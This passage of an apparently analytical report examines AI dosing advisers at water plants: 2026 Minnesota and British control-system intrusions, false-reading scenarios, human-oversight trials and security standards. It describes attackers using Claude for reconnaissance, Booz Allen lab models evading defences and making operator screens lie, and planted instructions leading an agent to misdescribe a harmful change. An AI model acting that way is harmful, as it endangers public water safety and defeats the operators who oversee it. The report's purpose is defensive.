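| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Automated controls affected | Service continued, city declared a local emergency |
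| Nine systems in Michigan | Activity consistent with the federal warning | All kept operating safely, no known threat to public health |

*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that an operator in Braham found the treatment plant's pump not working on a Monday morning. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that water stored in the town's tower prevented worse consequences. Because a full tower can supply water whatever the screens show, it gave the staff time to respond.

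The FBI and EPA also found that the effects depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. Bainbridge's concern about lost practice therefore applies directly to security. A waterworks that has followed an AI's dosing advice for years needs operators who can still choose a dose when the network fails, perhaps at several sites at once.

Most of the reported effects were obvious because utilities couldn't reach their own equipment. However, at least one organisation noticed discrepancies in the control programs at several sites and then found altered project files. A utility that regains access to its controllers therefore can't assume that the attackers changed only the passwords.

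The FBI and EPA did not say who was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported, citing several US officials, that intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely source. But as of 4 August the federal government had not officially confirmed this, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

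These attacks and the Iranian-affiliated campaign in the joint advisory both struck Rockwell controllers at water utilities in the same month. However, the advisory lists different Rockwell models, and the notice on the July attacks does not mention falsified readings on displays. The same group may have been responsible for both, but the lockouts in Minnesota are not evidence that anyone there saw a false reading.

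### A British power generator

Much less is known about an attack in Britain at around the same time. The Telegraph reported from its own sources that suspected Iranian hackers had shut down a power plant for four days in July, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). Michael Shanks, an energy minister, confirmed a cyber incident at an unnamed "small-scale energy generator". A government spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* said there had been no risk to the wider energy system.

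In these statements, the government neither confirmed that the shutdown lasted four days nor blamed Iran. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* calls the site a gas-turbine plant, but Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported in late August that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. An executive at the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents.

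A four-day shutdown could mean that the attackers damaged the control system, or that the owner kept a working plant switched off until engineers had checked every controller. Without an account of how the attackers got in or what they changed, we can't tell from the case whether the operators saw false information.

### Misleading a model without touching it

An AI that advises operators depends on the same controllers, servers and displays that intruders have reached in these cases. Intruders can therefore make the AI give wrong advice, or make its correct advice useless, without knowing that it is there.

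The table shows how this could happen at the invented waterworks on a normal night, when the dose is 2.0, the chlorine demand is 1.5 and the true residual is 0.5. Any reading the intruder falsifies is 0.4 too high.

| What the intruder changes | Residual the model receives | What the operator sees | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings on the shared server | 0.9 | Residual 0.9, advice to dose 1.6 | Display supports the wrong advice |
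| Only the readings sent to the model | 0.9 | Residual 0.5, advice to dose 1.6 | Display contradicts the wrong advice |
| Only the readings on the display | 0.5 | Residual 0.9, advice to dose 2.0 | Display contradicts the correct advice |
| Only the recommendation on the display | 0.5 | Residual 0.5, apparent advice to dose 1.6 | Operator sees advice the model never gave |
| Controller program, so that the pump never delivers more than 1.6 | 0.1 | Residual 0.1, advice to dose 2.4 | A higher setting has no effect |

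The first row repeats the third night. In the third row, the model is right, but an operator who checks its advice against the screen will be misled. The screen shows a residual well above the target, so the operator rejects the recommendation and cuts the dose to 1.6, and the true residual falls to 0.1. Training operators to question the AI would make this outcome more likely.

The last row resembles the override that the FBI found, although the agencies do not describe which limits it affected. Suppose the altered controller also reports whatever dose the operator entered. The model receives a residual of 0.1 at a reported dose of 2.0, calculates a demand of 1.9 and recommends 2.4. Three hours later the residual is still 0.1, so it recommends 2.8, and then 3.2. The model's arithmetic is correct for its inputs, but the operator may well conclude that the AI is broken. If the intruder then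 removes the limit, the pump will deliver 3.2 and the residual will rise to 1.7, more than three times the target.

A hand test would expose a false reading, but with the altered controller it would only confirm the low residual. The operator would have to check the pump itself or how quickly the chlorine tank is emptying.

The agencies did not report in the joint advisory how the intruders changed the data on the victims' displays. If they altered values inside the controllers, any AI that took its data from those controllers would have received the false values too. If they altered only the display software, an AI with its own data connection would have received the true values. A falsified display alone therefore does not show that an AI at the same plant would have given wrong advice.

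### No manipulated AI in the official record

None of the US agencies' documents on these intrusions describes an attacker manipulating an industrial AI. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the agencies do not report whether any of the victims used AI. A small town that left its controllers on the open internet may not have had any.

If a plant used AI, investigators might not record its part in an incident, and a published summary might not mention it. The FBI and its partners classify altered displays as "data manipulation", a category from a standard catalogue of attack techniques. False readings that led a model to recommend the wrong dose would fit the same category.

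Investigators are least likely to hear about the deceptions that work best. The operator in Braham found a stopped pump, but the operator on the third night at the waterworks would see nothing wrong. If people later fell ill, the utility might blame the model or the operator without looking for an intruder.

Suppose investigators recognise and publish one in ten cases of a manipulated AI. If there had been five cases, the chance that none became public would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 50 cases, it would be about 0.5%. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but the calculation shows why an empty record is better evidence against frequent attacks than against occasional ones.

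Such attacks may also be rare because an attacker who can stop a pump with a factory password does not need to study a dosing model. CyberAv3ngers evidently wanted publicity, which slightly wrong advice would not have brought. Hidden manipulation is more useful to someone who wants to cause damage over a long period, as the makers of Stuxnet did.

The advisories also can't show how likely an intrusion is at a particular plant, because they don't count the exposed devices that were not attacked. Laboratory researchers assume that an attacker has inside access, and the recorded intrusions justify taking that assumption seriously, at least where controllers are connected to the internet.

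### Intruders who use AI

Attackers have also begun to use AI to find their way into industrial networks. Two of the reports about this come from Dragos and Booz Allen Hamilton, which sell security services and so have a commercial interest in showing that the threat is serious.

In May 2026, Dragos reported an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations in which the attacker used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to explore the networks. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route into control equipment, according to Help Net Security. There was no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Dragos found that the AI had reduced the time and expertise needed to plan the approach but had not produced a new kind of exploit.

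Booz Allen tested advanced AI models in an isolated laboratory network that represented a factory. The models achieved all eight goals the company had set, and in the last test they took control of a robotic arm and moved it. In another test, a model replaced the contents of the operator display and recognised that it could send commands to controllers while making the "operator screens lie". In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

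Security measures slowed the models or flagged their activity, but the models often found another route. They mostly relied on default passwords and ordinary features of the equipment, as the 2023 intruders did. Help Net Security's account gives no count of failed runs, so the eight successes do not show how reliably the models could repeat them. The test also took place on a network Booz Allen had built, where the models could experiment without risk to a real process.

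In their August advisory, the NSA and its partners reported that attackers had used AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens controllers and had disguised them as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring targets and developing their capabilities to prepare for later disruption. The disguise could work especially well at a plant with an AI adviser, because staff there expect software to collect readings from the controllers all day.

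Sabin connects these scripts to the attacks on US water systems, but the official documents do not establish that link. The scripts were written for Siemens controllers, and the FBI and EPA had observed the July lockouts only on Rockwell controllers. Help Net Security reports that nobody has publicly attributed the water attacks or the British shutdown to AI.

If intruders can work as fast as the model in Booz Allen's quickest run, operators will have less time to notice them. At the invented waterworks, where recommendations come every three hours, an intruder who broke in just after one recommendation and took 16 minutes to reach the readings would have more than two and a half hours to falsify them before the next.

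## Trials of measures against over-reliance and misreading

An intruder's false readings and a model's mistakes both do harm when somebody acts on them. Measures that help operators spot wrong advice could protect against both, but they may also lead operators to reject correct advice.

The earlier formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI helps to weigh these effects. With c and w for the shares of correct and wrong advice that operators follow, a for the AI's accuracy and h for the operators' own, it gives

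change in accuracy = (1 − a)h × (fall in w) − a(1 − h) × (fall in c).

If an AI is right 90% of the time and its users are right 80% of the time when they don't follow its advice, a measure has to reduce the share of wrong advice they follow by 2.25 percentage points for every point it takes off the share of correct advice they follow, or overall accuracy falls. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the required reduction is about 25 points. A measure can therefore succeed in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong and still reduce accuracy in daily use. A waterworks might accept that, because a dose that leaves no chlorine in the water does far more harm than a slight change to a good recommendation.

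### Warnings about AI error

The easiest measure is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. Students and people recruited online played clinicians deciding whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, which depended only on whether most cells were dark or light. An AI labelled the first 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same 60 to 40 split of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

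In the first experiment, some participants read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. In the other two experiments, participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
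|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the only significant difference between groups was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in the second half of the samples with AI advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy. The averages fit that conclusion, but the difference between the error-rate and accuracy groups could easily be due to chance.

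The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on. Across both experiments, warned participants made errors on about 24% of these samples and unwarned participants on about 32%. Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning kept people from carrying the AI's bias into their own later decisions. Once the AI was off in the third experiment, only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI. But the evidence is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

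A warning also leaves people to work out which recommendations are wrong. In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed it more than the others did, even though they estimated afterwards that it had erred 22% of the time, close to the true 17%.

The warnings did not lead participants to make more mistakes where the AI was right. However, they could judge most of those samples almost perfectly by eye, so rejecting good advice would have led to few mistakes. A doctor who needs the advice is more likely to make a mistake by distrusting it.

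### A traffic light for each recommendation

In their second trial, Qazi and colleagues asked 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. One group saw only the recommendations. With each recommendation, the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a confidence rating for the case and a coloured light.

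The rating was the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the trial's registration by Qazi and colleagues. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the advice, so only two of the three models were rating another model's output. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). According to Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registrations, the score depends heavily on the final diagnosis, which earns up to 18 points per case, while each plausible alternative or correct finding earns one.

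This is the best evidence so far that a signal on the screen can help professionals who receive wrong advice. But the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the others would produce nearly the same result. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so either one might account for the benefit.

#### When the models err together

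Suppose ChatGPT's stated accuracy is 85%. If two models rate a recommendation at 95%, the light turns red only if the third rates it below 65%. If all three make the same mistake and rate the recommendation at 95%, the light is orange, and a physician could reasonably conclude that the recommendation is better than usual.

Different models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

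*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three models have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + 2r) / 3.

At a correlation of 0.77, the variance of the three models' average error is about 0.85 times that of a single model, so the typical error shrinks by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. On this measure, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

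Forecasting and law differ from rating a diagnosis, so these figures cannot be applied to it directly. But the trial probably overstated how well the light would work in a hospital. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the rating models judged mistakes none of them had made. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, one of the three raters is the model that produced it, and may be less likely to mark it as wrong.

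Models can also fail together because they read the same false information. On the third night at the waterworks, three dosing models connected to the falsified server would all recommend 1.6, and a light that shows whether they agree would be green.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to interrupt people so that they think before they accept an answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that medicine and aviation already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this.

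Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

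| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people who worked without the AI still did much better on meals the AI misjudged. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

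The nearly equal accuracy over all meals suggests that forcing made participants less accurate when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, participants must have been right on about 72% of the others when they saw the advice at once, and on about 67% with forcing. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. This estimate is rough because it rests on rounded averages whose uncertainty is about as large as the apparent loss. Still, a plant cannot decide whether to adopt forcing from results on wrong advice alone.

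Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs under which they over-relied least. On the complete task, which included choosing the replacement, forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who do not. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient.

#### Newer tests

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, a subtler measure that gives people only part of the reasoning and leaves them to complete it. In two studies, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

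Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy mental effort. One possible reason is that people have much less to go on when predicting violence than when judging a plate of food, where they can see the bread. Their first answer would then be uncertain and give them little protection against a confident recommendation.

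A trial with physicians shows the drawback of deciding first more clearly. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after answering. The researchers did not plant errors, and the AI alone scored higher than either group. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

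Answering first also took 57 seconds longer per case (688 seconds against 631). That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the procedure. An extra minute or so matters little at a waterworks that gets a recommendation every three hours, but it may be too long when many alarms go off at once.

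People who have committed to an answer may be slow to give it up, which helps if the AI is wrong. Everett and colleagues measured only the harm this does when the AI is right. A hospital would need a trial that also includes wrong advice, in realistic proportions.

Forming an opinion before seeing an AI's output may also help doctors keep patients' trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about fictional consultations were wary of diagnostic AI, but not when the doctor had formed an opinion first.

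### Questions and counter-evidence

In a philosophical paper, Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways to make operators reflect on advice as they use it. A reflection machine asks the operator questions about the decision. A defeater is information that counts against the advice or the reasons for trusting it. They argue that both would reduce automation bias, but they do not test either one.

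During the storm, a reflection machine could have prompted the waterworks operator to explain why 1.9 was enough for such cloudy water. A defeater beside the recommendation could have read, "Turbidity has tripled. The model does not use turbidity." The defeater would help an operator who had not looked at the turbidity reading. An operator who had seen the reading and deferred anyway might benefit more from having to give a reason.

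*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends similar prompts at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" This is also advice from a position paper. The nurses in the Ohio State experiment paid little attention to annotations that should have made them doubt a wrong prediction, so showing counter-evidence may not be enough. Operators may also learn to type a standard answer if the questions appear with every recommendation.

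Writing useful defeaters requires knowing a model's weaknesses. Engineers can list the readings that a dosing model ignores, but not the faults they haven't discovered. On the third night, a defeater that drew on the falsified readings would have supported the wrong advice. A question about when someone last tested the water by hand might have shown that the advice was wrong.

### Training

The traffic-light trial admitted only physicians with at least ten hours of training. Like *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, it had no untrained group, so neither trial shows how much the training helped.

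*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI and then did an exercise with a chatbot. A pilot can show whether such teaching is practical. To find out whether it protects patients, researchers would have to randomly assign working clinicians to the course and test some months later how they respond to wrong AI advice.

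Indirect evidence suggests that teaching is less effective than measures applied at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of clinical diagnosis in which such measures improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about biases did. Those studies concerned doctors' own errors of judgement, so they may not apply to advice from an AI.

### Planted errors and manual practice

Researchers plant errors to measure over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations also insert known errors into AI output and give workers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They do not report a trial of this.

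Planting errors in the AI's recommendations would show much sooner how often operators follow wrong advice. If the AI at the waterworks is wrong once in a hundred times, it takes 500 shifts to collect 20 wrong recommendations. Planting an error in one recommendation in 20 would cut that to about 100 shifts. It would also give operators a reason to check, because the checking time per error found would fall from more than eight hours to less than an hour and a half.

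Each check still takes five minutes, and software must stop a planted dose before it reaches the pump. Operators who expect tests may also mistake a real anomaly for one. Mitchell and colleagues add that recording missed errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the records to judge performance.

They also recommend that people regularly do their job without AI. The colonoscopy studies give some reason to worry about lost skill, but they did not test a schedule of unaided practice. Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that practice needs feedback. After the AI was off, participants who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples it had got wrong, while participants who had never used it misclassified 6%. Without feedback, operators practising unaided could likewise repeat errors they learned from a faulty model. At the waterworks,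 a hand test some hours after each unaided dose would show operators whether they had chosen well.

### A second reader

A second person might catch what the first one misses. If two operators each follow 60% of wrong advice independently, and either can veto it, only 36% will get past both. The share of correct advice they accept will also fall, from 95% for one operator to about 90% for two. By the formula at the start of this section, that improves accuracy when the AI is right 90% of the time but reduces it at 99%, if all errors count the same.

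However, two readers are rarely independent. Both see the same recommendation, and the second may see that a colleague has already approved it. If the second operator simply agrees with the first, the pair follows 60% of wrong advice and uses twice the working time. A plant could make the readers more independent by hiding the first decision from the second reader, or by having one reader work from a hand test without seeing the AI's advice. Both precautions are reasonable, but the trials above did not test them.

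An AI can also be the second reader, giving its opinion after the physician has answered. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who worked this way scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. The part of the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This is direct evidence of a benefit, though from a system that was mostly right.

The AI's opinion was not fully independent either. Physicians pasted their answers into the system with the case. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not keep the two steps separate. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's mistaken first diagnosis can lead a model to a wrong answer, which then seems to confirm the mistake. It proposes, as an idea to test,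 recording both judgements separately before sharing them. Software could enforce this by sending the physician's answer only after the AI has finished its analysis.

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* describes a second-read safety check as one possible use of software that detects prostate cancer. The study compared the software with pathologists working unaided, so it does not show how pathologists would respond if the software disagreed with them.

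### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as searching maintenance records, drafting an order and changing a setting. Developers often make it ask for permission along the way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Suppose an agent at the waterworks makes 200 requests a night and one of them is dangerous. Reading them all at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes. An operator who approves them all unread will decide correctly on 99.5% of them, but will approve the dangerous one every night.

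Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents ask for approval less often and make each request meaningful. Developers can set limits within which an agent needs no permission, require explicit checks before consequential steps, and use software to verify whatever needs no judgement. The agent at the waterworks could file readings freely but never change an alarm limit. If only the night's four dose changes needed approval, the operator could spend ten minutes on each, including a hand test, and finish in 40 minutes. The danger is that the engineers might fail to foresee an action and so leave it off the list of those needing approval.

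Agents can also present related steps for review as a batch. This lets people judge a change as a whole, but one careless approval covers every step, and any step the agent has already carried out may be hard to undo. When the steps operate equipment, people have to review them before the agent acts.

Operators can also misread an agent's request for approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If an attacker has planted instructions in a document the agent reads, the agent may describe a harmful change as routine maintenance. An approval screen should therefore show the exact command, taken from the software that will execute it, alongside the agent's description.

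An organisation could detect fatigue by watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. This pattern could also mean that staff have become more skilled, and testing whether they catch planted errors would help to tell the two apart. Mitchell and colleagues worry that reviewers' fatigue could also affect the agents. An agent trained on people's approvals may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept.

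Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that users evaluate a search result but authorise an agent's action. This difference explains why a mistake with an agent may do more harm, but it does not show that people cannot learn to review requests well. Much of the evidence on fatigue comes from programmers' own accounts, and the paper does not test its recommendations. A direct test would be to hide the same few harmful requests among 10, 100 or 500 harmless ones and count how many of the harmful ones people approve.

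### The measures compared

The table lists what each measure is meant to reduce, the best evidence for it among these studies, and its costs.

| Measure | Risk addressed | Best evidence | Known or likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Over-reliance | Vicente and Matute: clear benefit in one experiment, little while the AI was on in another | None found on easy samples |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Over-reliance, misreading of confidence | Qazi and colleagues: score 7.6 points higher among 72 physicians | False reassurance when models share a mistake |
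| Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice | Over-reliance | Buçinca and colleagues: people followed 48% of wrong advice instead of 64%. No benefit in the psychiatric experiment | About a minute per case in one trial, possibly less use of good advice |
| Partial explanations | Over-reliance | *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*: less reliance on wrong suggestions in two studies | Effort to complete the reasoning |
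| Reflection machines and defeaters | Over-reliance, misreading | Proposed by Jovchevski and colleagues, not tested | Time to answer, risk of routine replies |
| Training | Over-reliance, misreading | Wrong advice still harmed trained physicians, but the trials had no untrained group | 10 to 20 hours per person |
| Planted errors at work | Complacency | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, not tested | Extra checks, surveillance of staff |
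| Regular manual practice | Loss of skill | Indirect, from studies of colonoscopy | Loss of the AI's help during practice |
| Second human reader | Over-reliance, omission errors | No trial among these studies | Twice the working time, more good advice rejected |
| AI as second reader | Omission errors | Everett and colleagues: scores rose from 75% to 82%, without planted errors | Some answers became worse |
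| Fewer, more detailed approval requests | Routine consent to agents' actions | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, not tested | Harmful actions outside the rules go unreviewed |

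## Security guidance, engineering standards and law

The measures in those trials take effect when a person judges advice. Security agencies, standards committees and legislators can also influence how a plant connects its computers, what a pump can be made to do and what a vendor has to disclose.

The recommendations are based on expert judgement and lessons from incidents, and seldom on experiments. CISA interviewed plant owners and operators in five sectors for its advice on industrial communication, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026). The companies that contributed to the AI guidance CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 include BP, but also the security vendors Cisco, Fortinet and Nozomi Networks.

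Expert judgement is enough to support some of the claims, such as that an intruder can't use a network connection that doesn't exist. Expert judgement is weaker evidence about how people behave. CISA and its partners state that human oversight helps to detect and correct an AI's errors, but they cite no study for this, and the experiments with planted errors show how often oversight fails.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

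CISA and its partners advise owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job as well as AI. Owners who still want AI then decide how it gets its data.

The agencies prefer to have a computer inside the plant send selected readings to an outside model, so that the AI needs no standing access. The easiest method is to let the model log in to the plant's archive and fetch what it needs, but anyone who takes over the model's account can then use the same connection to get in. Where data pass to business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through an intermediate store that staff can audit. A one-way link like the one Jacobs uses does not stop falsified readings from being sent out.

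#### Control and fallback

The agencies also advise owners to limit how far an AI can control equipment without human involvement. If the AI only makes recommendations, these can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it acts directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice, so the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person should step in. For example, the dosing model at the waterworks might be allowed to change the dose by up to 0.1 milligrams per litre but need the operator's approval for larger changes.

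Every process that uses AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual work. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they make that switch, and add AI failures to their emergency plans. Organisations may not be able to work manually for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

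A fallback also needs a trigger. On the third night at the waterworks, the display shows the target residual of 0.5 after the operator lowers the dose. The AI therefore appears to be performing perfectly, and no threshold based on those readings would switch it off.

For this reason, checking the AI against other sensors may be the most valuable recommendation for the waterworks. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare AI output with vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or with what they can see and hear. The operator's hand test is one such check. A second chlorine analyser would be another, but only if its signal did not pass through the server that the intruder controls.

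#### What to ask of vendors

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and may need an internet connection for it to work. The agencies advise owners to negotiate contracts under which the vendor has to:

- describe the AI features in the product and where the models run
- supply a list of the software's components
- tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice
- state how it will use the plant's data
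- let the operator switch AI features off under agreed conditions

They also suggest asking whether the product can work on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

The duty to report improper advice could help operators directly. If Jacobs or a competitor found that its model underestimated chlorine demand in storms, it would have to tell the waterworks, which could then display a warning beside the recommendation whenever turbidity rose. But the vendor has these duties only if it agrees to them, and a small town has little bargaining power over a large supplier.

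#### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' firmest judgement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can produce plausible but false information. They do not say how reliable a model would have to be, so it is hard to tell whether they would accept a better one.

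This advice would rule out a language model that sets the chlorine dose. It would not clearly rule out the one in the office that drafts handover notes, although a false note could lead the night operator to skip the hand test. The operator would formally make that decision, but would be relying on the model's note.

The agencies' worked example also barely covers what people do with wrong advice. In it, a fictional company considers an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. The company wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it requires false alarms to be rare. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. It does not consider that a generator could fail without warning after the maintenance crew has come to rely on the forecasts, and none of its success measures would show whether the crew can spot a wrong forecast.

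### Zones, conduits and signed readings

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. It includes a method for deciding which connections a plant should allow. Engineers divide the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between zones. They then assess what an intruder could do in each zone and assign the zone a target security level from 1 to 4.

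The levels describe the misuse a zone should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills. Level 3 attackers know industrial systems and use sophisticated methods, and level 4 attackers also have extensive resources and strong motivation. The people who got into controllers with a factory password in 2023 needed no more than level 2 skills, while Stuxnet's makers were clearly at level 4.

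The invented waterworks could have four zones: the office computers, the plant servers and operator display, the controllers and pump, and any safety equipment, which, under the standards, should be separate from the rest. The conduit from the servers to the office would carry only outgoing data, and the one from the display to the controllers would carry only doses and readings. The model, the display and the server that feeds both would still share a zone, so the boundaries, which only slow movement between zones, would not protect them from an intruder already inside it.

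A guide that CISA and other US departments published in April 2026 also makes defining zones and conduits a priority, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*. Under "zero trust", a plant assumes an intruder may already be inside and keeps checking users and devices, even on its own network. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* lists some of the consequences. Remote users should prove their identity in more than one way and connect through a single guarded computer. Owners should more closely monitor and restrict access to old equipment that can't support modern protections.

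An attack can come through a permitted connection. An opinion article in Eurasia Review notes that an engineer's workstation must sometimes program a controller, so an intruder who takes over the workstation can use the same connection. The article recommends that buyers ask for evidence of bounded write access, which means limits on what a connected computer can change, and that a plant's defences be tested against misleading displays. Although the article is opinion, its concern about workstations fits the 2026 intrusions, in which the intruders used the manufacturers' own programming software.

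#### Proof of where a reading came from

Many plant devices accept any message that arrives in the right format, so an intruder on the network can impersonate a chlorine analyser or alter its readings in transit. A digital signature would let the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone had changed it, and the message could stay readable. Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but Help Net Security reports that upgrading a component can cost as much as the original. Many operators also assumed that secure communication means encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace.

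On the third night, signing would help only if the display and the model checked the analyser's signature themselves. The intruder alters the readings on the server, after they have arrived from the analyser. If the server checks the signature and then passes on a plain number, the display and the model will receive the false 0.9 and be unable to detect the change.

#### The NIST draft

NIST released a draft fourth revision of its guide to operational technology security on 21 September 2026. The draft adds water and wastewater to its introduction to industrial sectors, and gives more advice on keeping inventories of equipment and monitoring networks. It also has new guidelines on applying zero trust and on protecting system management functions. Staff use these functions to configure and administer a plant's systems, and intruders who gain access to them can rewrite a controller's program.

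NIST's list of the main changes to its OT cybersecurity guide does not mention AI, but advice on protecting a server applies equally to one that runs a dosing model. This is the first full public draft of the update, after a preliminary draft in January that Jamison covered in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* (2026). Comments are open until 30 November 2026, and the September 2023 edition remains the final version until NIST completes the revision.

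### From a false reading to a dangerous dose

On the third night, false readings led the operator to cut the dose from 2.0 to 1.6. To show how these protections work together, the table follows the attack from the first break-in to the town's water and lists, for each step, a barrier that could stop it.

| Step | Barrier | If the operator trusts the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder enters the plant network | No plant equipment exposed to the internet, no factory passwords, guarded remote access | Still works |
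| Intruder reaches the server with the readings | Zone boundary that allows only listed connections | Still works |
| Intruder adds 0.4 to each reading | Signed readings, checked by the display and the model | Still works |
| Model receives 0.9 | Automatic comparison with a separately connected analyser | Still works if a mismatch stops the advice |
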